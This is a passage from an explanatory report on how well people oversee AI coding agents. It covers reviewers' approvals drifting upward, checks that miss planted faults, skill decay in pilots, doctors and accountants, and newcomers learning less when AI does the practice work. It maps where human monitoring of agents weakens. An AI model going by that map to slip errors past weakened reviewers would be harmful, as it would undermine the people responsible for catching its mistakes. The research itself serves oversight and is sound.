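More direct evidence about attention comes from people who review agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects. They approved 30.1 percent of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 percent in the later half. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

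In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. Agents also weren't proposing smaller changes, which would have been easier to approve. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, a growing backlog and habit. They think habit under a growing workload fits best because reviewers commented less as they approved more.

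More approvals and fewer comments don't necessarily show that reviewers are checking less. Reviewers usually comment when they find a fault, so better code would produce the same pattern. All the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time.

A follow-up study makes simple inattention a slightly less likely explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined about 10,000 comments from the same group of reviewers. The comments did not become less varied, less technically specific or less likely to ask for something. People who were barely reading would probably write vaguer comments. But the comments would look the same if reviewers read some changes as carefully as ever and approved the rest with little checking.

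Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to carry out an action but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. They may be saving their attention for decisions that matter, but most individual actions are also harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic also reports that reviewers in a study of 1,053 people missed most of the dangerous actions, and missed more as sessions lengthened. The company had an interest in this result because it was arguing for fewer manual approvals in its own product.

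### Checking that finds nothing

People can put effort into checking and still miss a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions.

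Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts. In 65 attempts, they did at least one check beyond the supplied tests, but many of these checks could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

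They were also confident when they missed a fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five 79 percent of the time. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the faults and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. With only 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that using agents a lot makes someone good at monitoring them.

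A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 attempts when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, which may make the results look worse than they would in real work.

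### Data that would separate the two readings

Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes in 100 turns, and two experienced developers each interrupt it nine times. One stops seven of the mistakes and interrupts twice because she has changed her mind. The other stops two mistakes and interrupts seven times because the agent is slow. Both have an interruption rate of 9 percent, but only the first is monitoring well.

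To tell skilled monitoring from fading attention, researchers need to know when the agent was wrong. They could then measure what share of its mistakes each person stopped, by refusing or interrupting, and how often that person stopped work that was fine. As people gain experience, the share of serious mistakes they stop should rise if they are becoming skilled monitors, without their stopping more good work, and fall if their attention is fading. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first sessions, since those who go on to use an agent five times a day may differ from those who give up. They should also count minor and serious mistakes separately, because a sensible person lets more of the minor ones through.

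The evidence on code review doesn't include the share of approved changes that later turn out to be faulty. That share should stay level or fall if reviewers are approving more because the agents have improved. If it rises while the agents' code is no worse, the reviewers are probably missing more faults.

Few mistakes in real work are both serious and easy to identify afterwards, so a company might plant harmless ones and see who notices. But it would have to plant them sparingly, because developers who found one every morning would start reading carefully again, and the company would overestimate how well they normally check. If it planted one in every 500 edits, it would need many developers or many months to learn anything about how their attention changes.

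## How experienced workers lose skills they no longer practise

A developer who has stopped reading an agent's edits closely can start again at any time, but doing so will help her much less if she has forgotten how to trace an error through code she didn't write. Bainbridge feared this kind of skill decay in plant operators. Researchers look for it by measuring unassisted performance, which is how well someone does the task without the machine.

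People may also perform worse without the machine because they put in less effort or have got into the habit of waiting for it to point things out. They can probably correct a habit fairly quickly once they notice it, but they have to relearn a lost skill.

Some skill losses are harmless. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers with automatic gearboxes, who no longer need to change gear by hand. The loss becomes a problem when people are still responsible for a task but no longer understand it well enough to step in when the automation fails.

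### Which skills fade first

Aviation researchers have studied forgetting for decades because regulators need to know how long a pilot can safely go without flying. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, if they had learned them well. But their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These included remembering the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

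Casner and colleagues see this difference in the rules for pilots. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thinking, is six months.

Debugging depends mostly on the skills that faded in the experiment. A developer has to remember what she has ruled out, picture what the program is doing and decide what to check next. The pilots' results don't show how quickly she would lose these skills, but they suggest she would still type fluently long after she had become slow at finding faults.

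The pilots in the 1971 experiment did no flying at all, but a developer with an agent works on code every day, so it is also harder to say when she last practised. She reads some of the code, which gives her some practice at reading, but she may not have traced a difficult fault for months. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on keeping skills, compares automated systems to the military, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never do for real.

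### Why good results hide the loss

Suppose a team has 100 bugs to fix. The agent fixes 95, and the developer fixes four of the other five, so together they fix 99. A year later, she can fix only two of every five bugs the agent leaves. The team still fixes 97, although she has lost half her ability. If a new model has also raised the agent's share to 98, the team fixes almost 99 on average, and its records show almost no change.

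If the agent becomes unavailable and she has to work on all 100 bugs herself, she will fix about 40 instead of 80. The team can find this out in advance only by testing her without the agent, which it has little reason to do while its results are good.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. To test hand-eye skills, the researchers switched off the autopilot and, in some flights, also the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer. To test cognitive skills, they took away the navigation computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. Another pilot in the cockpit carried out orders but gave no advice.

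| Task without the automation | Share with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, steering by hand without the flight director | 2% |
| Keeping to the assigned altitude in the same conditions | 10% |
| Keeping to the assigned speed in the same conditions | 15% |
| Setting the course for the final approach, without the navigation computer | 25% |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 38% |
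| Reaching the correct point for abandoning the landing | 44% |

The pilots were a little rusty at steering by hand, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Their navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error. Nearly all could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

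The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. Pilots almost always remarked that something was odd, but often did not follow it up. When one altimeter gave a false reading, the five pilots who did not compare it with the others in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised such failures in training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

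Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills only if they follow along while the computer navigates. That may be right, but pilots who were tired or bored that day would also have let their minds wander and made more mistakes, even if they had lost no skill.

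This study measured ability, but only once. It had no earlier tests of the same pilots and no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon, so some of the errors may have been just as common before the computers arrived, particularly in the airspeed test, where every reading in the cockpit was wrong. The contrast between steering and navigating is more convincing, because the same pilots did both and the contrast matches the 1971 result.

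### Fewer growths found without AI

A colonoscopy study from Poland includes the earlier measurement that the pilot study lacks. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

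Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied past records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the system.

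In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent (of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, but they found them in 145. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

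The study measured doctors' performance on real patients, not their confidence or opinions. But detection rates also depend on the patients, who differed between the two groups. The second group contained more men, who have more adenomas, but was slightly younger. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient had alarming symptoms.

### What else could explain the fall

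Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have been rushed or tired. The figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A change in the patients seems at least as likely an explanation, because those from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. For more than a third of all the patients, the records give no reason for the examination.

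The results with AI fit this explanation too. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also below the old rate without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Healthier patients would lower both rates, but so would a decline in the doctors' performance that the AI only partly made up for. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

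Budzyń and colleagues conclude that a trial could overstate the benefit of AI if using it had made the doctors worse at working without it. A trial that compared only the examinations in the second period would show a detection rate of 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it, but some of that difference could come from the doctors' loss of skill.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two secondary measures that did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the average number of adenomas found per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop was about the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed significance. The second measure supports the objection better, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. If they were missing more growths, these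 were mostly the less dangerous ones.

The doctors' continued practice is a better reason to doubt that they had lost their skill. On average, each did about 42 colonoscopies in the first period and 34 without AI in the second, plus others with AI. People don't usually forget a skill they have used for 28 years while they still use it every week. Osmani also thought three months was very short for a true loss and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy with AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may search less thoroughly without it.

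van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors had moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need without AI. It is a reasonable idea, but the study did not measure whether doctors had got better at anything else. It did not even record how long they spent looking.

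In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori fairly describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Performance without AI probably fell in these centres, but the cause could be the patients, the doctors' habits or, least plausibly, lost skill.

### Later studies that found no loss

Two later colonoscopy studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was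 removed. By the end, three of the six had got worse and three had improved.

With so few doctors, the true final rate could plausibly have fallen as low as about 23 percent or risen as high as about 31 percent, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. The AI also didn't help these experienced doctors while they had it. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had no reason to get worse.

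Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the effect might be real but disappear once doctors stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes that explanation less convincing. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers tracked results with and without it for three years. The AI was still in use, as in Poland, but detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI even continued to improve without it, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). However, doctors may improve over three years regardless of AI, which could hide a small harmful effect.

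The Polish result therefore needs replication before anyone relies on its size. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after having used it.

### Cancer specialists who felt rusty

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment, and asked them directly about their skills. The software proposes a dose that should destroy the tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff review and adjust it. The researchers interviewed staff, ran workshops and sat in on 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

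Planning became 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better, but after a few months some staff grew uneasy. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, and now that happened less often. By the ninth month, at least three of the staff who prepare the plans said they had become slower at making them by hand.

Most of this evidence is people's opinions of their own skills, which can be too high or too low. A planner who is used to software that works in minutes may feel slow even if she works as fast as ever. The researchers asked a couple of planners to make a plan without AI. The paper reports that they managed it but took longer than they used to, though it gives no times from before or after. It also quotes physicists numbered 13 and 14, although it lists only 12 participants.

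The observations of behaviour are stronger evidence. One planner who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. This change of habit gave her about half as much practice, which could lead to a loss of skill later.

Some staff tried to keep their intuition from getting worse. One person made a plan without AI every week, and one team held a weekly bet in which everyone guessed what the AI would propose and the closest guess won a free coffee. Writing down the guesses would have given the team an easy way to measure whether their intuition was getting worse.

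During the year, the researchers also added a display to the system showing what colleagues had decided in earlier cases and why. Staff said it made them less inclined to accept the AI's plan automatically. This was probably good for the hospital, but it means the study doesn't show what would have happened over a year with the original software.

### Accountants whose software was taken away

Accountants at a firm studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had relied for years on software that kept track of fixed assets, the equipment and other property that a company owns and uses for a long time. The software had seemed effective, according to the team's earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), but managers replaced it with a less automated system. The accountants discovered only after the switch that they could no longer do the work. Digital Nation's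 *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

The accountants might have forgotten how to work out the loss when a client sells equipment. Suppose a client buys a van for 30,000 euros and spreads the cost evenly over five years, so the accounts record a cost of 6,000 euros a year. If the client sells the van after three years for 10,000 euros, the accountant has to know that its remaining value in the books is 12,000 euros and record a loss of 2,000. With the old software, she might only have entered the sale. She could produce correct accounts for years without thinking about how such a loss arises. One accountant told the researchers that with automation, you don't really start to "contemplate the deep origin of things".

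Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the loss as gradual. As the accountants relied more on the software, they became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed the loss, because the software kept producing the accounts.

Of all these cases, this is the clearest example of people being unable to do a job after losing the automation. The evidence about their ability comes from a breakdown at work, not a test. Nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the software arrived, so nobody can say how much each had forgotten. Having to learn an unfamiliar system at the same time may also have caused part of the trouble. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still thought the old software was highly beneficial, and felt that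 his team had been caught off guard because they had become complacent.

### How fast, how large and how reversible

Habits seem to change within months. The planner was making fewer plans by hand, and the Polish doctors may have been searching less carefully. Skills can also fade within months, but the best evidence for that comes from pilots who had stopped flying altogether. Most people who work with AI still get some practice, which should slow the loss. The accountants had used their software for years before anyone discovered the problem. A company could not use any of these cases to predict when its developers will need retraining, because none of them gives a rate of skill loss.

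The size of the loss is just as uncertain. Only the colonoscopy studies compared performance before and after AI was introduced, and their results range from a fall of six percentage points to no fall. Averages may also hide which skills have weakened. The pilots steered well but navigated badly, so a test that combined the two would have made them look moderately out of practice. A manager would learn more about a developer's skills by asking her to trace one difficult fault without the agent than by asking her to write ten simple functions.

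There is least evidence about whether people regain lost skills. To find out, researchers would have to measure a loss, give people time to practise without the machine and test them again. None of these studies did that. The Norwegian results could mean that people recovered quickly or that they had lost no skill in the first place. The research on adaptive allocation doesn't help either, because the studies Johnson pooled did not follow people's skills over the long term.

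Experienced workers probably have an advantage because they once learned the skill thoroughly, and the pilots' steering suggests that thorough learning can last a long time. But the pilots had also learned to navigate well, and that skill still faded. A company that keeps veterans on hand in case its agents fail shouldn't assume they can still do everything they could when it hired them.

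## How newcomers learn when AI does the practice work

Experienced pilots, doctors and accountants learned their skills before a machine took over the work. A junior developer who joins a team with a coding agent may never learn to trace a difficult fault if the agent does the work she would have practiced on. This would be a failure of skill formation, the first acquisition of a skill.

### Doing a task well and learning it

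Suppose two new programmers start on the same day, and in their first month one fixes ten bugs with an agent's help while the other fixes six without it. Their manager can see who got more done, but not who learned more about debugging. To find out, he would have to give both of them an unfamiliar bug some weeks later and have them fix it without the agent.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes what the manager wants to know as

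ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is how well someone does the task unassisted before a period of working with AI, and K₁ is how well she does it unassisted afterwards, including after a delay and on new problems. The change in her skill, ΔK = K₁ − K₀, does not include the quality of the work she hands in during that period. That quality can rise while ΔK stays at zero, and people can also learn a lot while doing badly in practice.

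Effort is often part of how people learn. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but make the learning last, such as having to recall a rule or find one's own mistake. A junior developer might wrongly blame a failed payment on the currency setting. If she has to work out why changing it didn't help, she learns something about both the setting and the payment. If the agent names the cause at once, she fixes the payment but learns less.

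Not every difficulty is desirable, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who received only reflection questions often didn't act on them. Students who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with it. All of them had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half could also ask a chatbot capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

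The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of either size. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

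The groups differed most on the debugging questions. The typical developer without AI had run into three errors while programming, compared with one in the AI group, and fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think that solving errors independently taught people the library. Their explanation fits the idea of desirable difficulties, but they noticed the pattern afterwards and did not vary the number of errors people ran into.

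More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, though they were new to the Trio library. An experienced developer who learned little about one library can probably catch up in an afternoon. A beginner may also lack general debugging skills, which take far longer to acquire, and the experiment doesn't show how much less of them she would learn by using AI.

The participants also had little reason to study, since they earned a flat fee and had instructions to finish as fast as they could. People who needed Trio for their work might have asked the chatbot more about it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chatbots because using an agent requires even less of the user.

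### Pupils with two kinds of chatbot

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a larger trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. Classes differed only in what pupils used for practice. Some had their notes and textbook, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a version that gave hints but not answers.

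| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no detectable difference) |

The 17 percent here is a share of the textbook group's score, or about five points out of 100. This loss was smaller than the developers', although both papers report 17 percent.

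Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. It could also have taught them mistakes, since it was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to a practice problem, but its errors of logic had no detectable effect on how pupils did on the matching exam problem. The pupils didn't notice how the chatbots affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

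Withholding answers is an easy change that seems to have prevented most of the harm. But the hint-giving chatbot also had correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, so the trial can't show how much the hints alone helped. Pupils who used this chatbot scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils with a textbook, but the exam didn't show that they had learned more.

### Students who learned more with AI

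Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of the plain chatbot result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. This gain of 0.28 standard deviations would move an average student past about 61 percent of those without AI.

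In a surprise test a week later, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, though the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). The first result should also be discounted somewhat, because students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of that test more often. Excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the first gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

Three differences could explain why these students gained and the developers lost. The students received lottery tickets for correct test answers, so they had a reason to learn. Most of them used the full 35 minutes, and the AI group spent more of its time reading and less writing. They also had to learn facts and explanations, which a chatbot can supply, whereas debugging and mathematics depend more on carrying out the steps oneself.

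Time probably matters, because outside a laboratory people use AI partly to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release. It reports that students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily solve and learned less from them. Fan adds that their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, where they could still have used AI.

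The harmful results are not typical of the experiments so far. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 others that had tested people without AI afterwards and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, but many of those experiments used specially designed tutors. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with more than 6,000 pupils. The most encouraging signs of lasting gains came when AI tutoring was part of a programme in which pupils practised until they had mastered the material, but even those gains were only marginally significant. Coding agents, by contrast, are designed to finish the job, so the pooled average is weak evidence of what a junior developer will learn from one.

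### Giving up sooner

People may also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised trials with 1,222 adults. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

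| Trial | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that check without knowing anything about fractions. The second trial screened people with a test before giving them the chatbot, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

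These adults mostly knew how to do fractions already, and they received the same pay whether or not they solved the last three problems. Some may have been annoyed to lose the chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing it, so the effect could have worn off within the hour. If it lasts, it would matter more to a junior developer than to these participants, because she has to persist with bugs she doesn't yet know how to fix.

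A logic-puzzle experiment suggests that limited help does not necessarily have this effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put six objects in order by following five rules. Each solved puzzle earned one point. For 20 minutes, some participants could trade 0.1 or 0.18 points, an amount assigned at random, to learn where one object belonged.

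After the help ended, all the groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those offered none and 87 for those offered expensive help. The higher price may have encouraged people to think before they paid. Each group had about 40 people, so the finding needs repeating before anyone builds a delay or a charge into a coding agent.

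### What people chose for themselves

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly chose who could use AI, but participants chose how to use it. Participants who asked it to explain things usually did better later than those who asked it to do the work.

| Unassisted result | Asked AI to do the work | Asked for explanations or hints |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' quiz on Trio | 24–39% (12 people) | 65–86% (12 people) |
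| Second fractions trial | 65% (189 people) | 76% (82 people) |
| Students' test after a week, compared with students without AI | 0.24 standard deviations lower (about 6 people) | 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 43 people) |

Shen and Tamkin sorted the developers into six patterns of use, each with two to seven people. The four people who had the chatbot write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Retyping the chatbot's code seemed to teach people no more than pasting it.

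The people who let the agent write their code and asked about it afterwards may have been better or keener developers to begin with, so their results don't show that a junior developer can learn just as well this way. Suppose strong developers score 80 percent on a quiz and weak ones 40, however they use AI. If the strong ones ask for explanations and the weak ones only delegate, the two groups' scores will differ by 40 points even though neither way of using AI has any effect.

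Some evidence counts against this explanation. In the second fractions trial, people who later asked for answers had done about as well on the initial test as those who later asked for hints. Contractor and Reyes found stronger evidence in six experiments, including the Turkish trial, in which researchers randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, people steered towards learning scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, the steering brought no detectable gain.

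How people use AI therefore probably affects what they learn, but by less than the results from the small groups of developers suggest. Steering how people use it is also only partly effective. Fan points out that researchers can give someone a chatbot that offers hints but can't make them think. In the puzzle experiment, the number of times people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but the share of time they spent working before they asked did, though only weakly.

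### Ten thousand competitive programmers

The longest experiments described so far lasted a few months, but developers take years to become experts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and earn ratings in contests. The data didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries after an error.

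After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved less. Those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain. But Yao found no reliable link among users who had reached the finals of two international contests that prohibit AI. In one of those contests, the newer programmers whose practice had shifted furthest towards signs of AI use tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

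This study was observational, and good programmers can also solve problems at the first attempt without AI. Codeforces contests are unsupervised too, so the ratings may reflect some help from AI. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who had used it to practise harder and kept out those who had used it instead of practising. People may also have practised differently because they knew an exam without AI was coming. The difference matters to a company because an exam that only selects people will help it hire good juniors but won't make the others learn.

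### When the job no longer provides practice

A junior developer can choose to ask for explanations only if she gets the work. Matthew Beane's 2019 study of surgeons showed how trainees can lose it. According to Yao's summary of the study, surgical robots gave the expert at the console control of the whole procedure. The expert needed trainees less, so the approved way of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees developed their own ways to learn.

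The robots had this effect because they let an expert work without a beginner's help, which didn't require them to be intelligent. A coding agent can do the same for a senior developer who used to give small repairs to a junior because she had no time for them. If she can now give them to the agent, the junior's training can stop without anyone deciding to end it. Beane's trainees also show that some newcomers will find practice elsewhere, but a hospital can't assume that most will when it staffs its operating theatres.

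In 12 of the 13 accounts from junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), AI had replaced their questions to senior colleagues about how to write something or which library to use. They still asked seniors about business rules and the overall design. Asking AI saves the senior's time, but a senior who answers a small question may also notice that the junior has misunderstood something larger. Most of the juniors thought they were learning less deeply than they would by reading and by trial and error.

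Engineers in another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026), reported using the debugger less, reading less documentation and learning new programming languages more superficially. Both studies rely on self-reports, and the Turkish pupils show how badly people can judge their own learning. The reports about activities are more believable than those about depth of learning, because people can remember whether they used a debugger more easily than they can know what they would have learned from it.

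There is little experimental evidence from real jobs. Yao describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues in which some patent lawyers drafted documents with AI, and all later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them scored either poorly or well. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

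### Who will check the agents later

Developers who can find an agent's mistakes today mostly learned how by making and fixing their own. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions to test the skills needed to oversee an agent, which include reading its code, recognising that something is wrong and working out why. The largest gap they found was in debugging, one of the skills an overseer most needs. Bainbridge raised the same concern about the next generation of plant operators.

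A shortage of skilled workers could take years to show. Suppose a company has ten developers who can trace the faults its agents miss, and one retires each year. The company has usually replaced them with juniors who spent five years repairing small bugs. If the agents take over those bugs this year, the juniors who are nearly trained can still fill the next few vacancies. The first replacement with no such practice would arrive in about five years, and until then the company may see only faster repairs in its records.

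The supply of future overseers could also shrink because companies hire fewer beginners. Fan cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. These declines may have other causes, and a smaller group of well-trained juniors could still be enough. The records that AI companies collect can't show whether enough overseers are being trained, because they don't measure what people can do alone. A company would have to test its juniors without the agent to find out, and it would have to start while it still has people who can teach them.

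## How reliance and skill loss can reinforce each other

A developer who gives more bugs to a coding agent gets less practice at debugging. As her skill declines, the agent becomes better relative to her, which gives her a reason to hand over even more. Experiments that last an hour or a few months can't show where this loop ends, so several research groups have modeled it with equations and worked out what would happen in the long run.

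### A model of skill and delegation

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one person who faces many similar tasks, such as bugs of about the same difficulty. Her skill, θ (theta), is how well she does the tasks unassisted, on a scale from 0 to 1 (the best possible performance). Her delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she hands to the AI.

Her skill grows when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them. She delegates more when the AI outperforms her and less when she outperforms the AI. In symbols:

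θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

θ′ and p′ are the rates at which skill and delegation change. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning, which is faster when she does more tasks herself and has more left to learn. Δpθ is forgetting, which is faster when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. Δ (delta) is the strength of forgetting relative to learning.

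The second equation compares her errors with those of the AI, whose skill is θₐ. Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more. She adjusts her delegation at speed κ (kappa). The factors in front of the brackets slow changes in skill and delegation near 0 and 1, so both stay within that range.

If her employer fixes the delegation level, her skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

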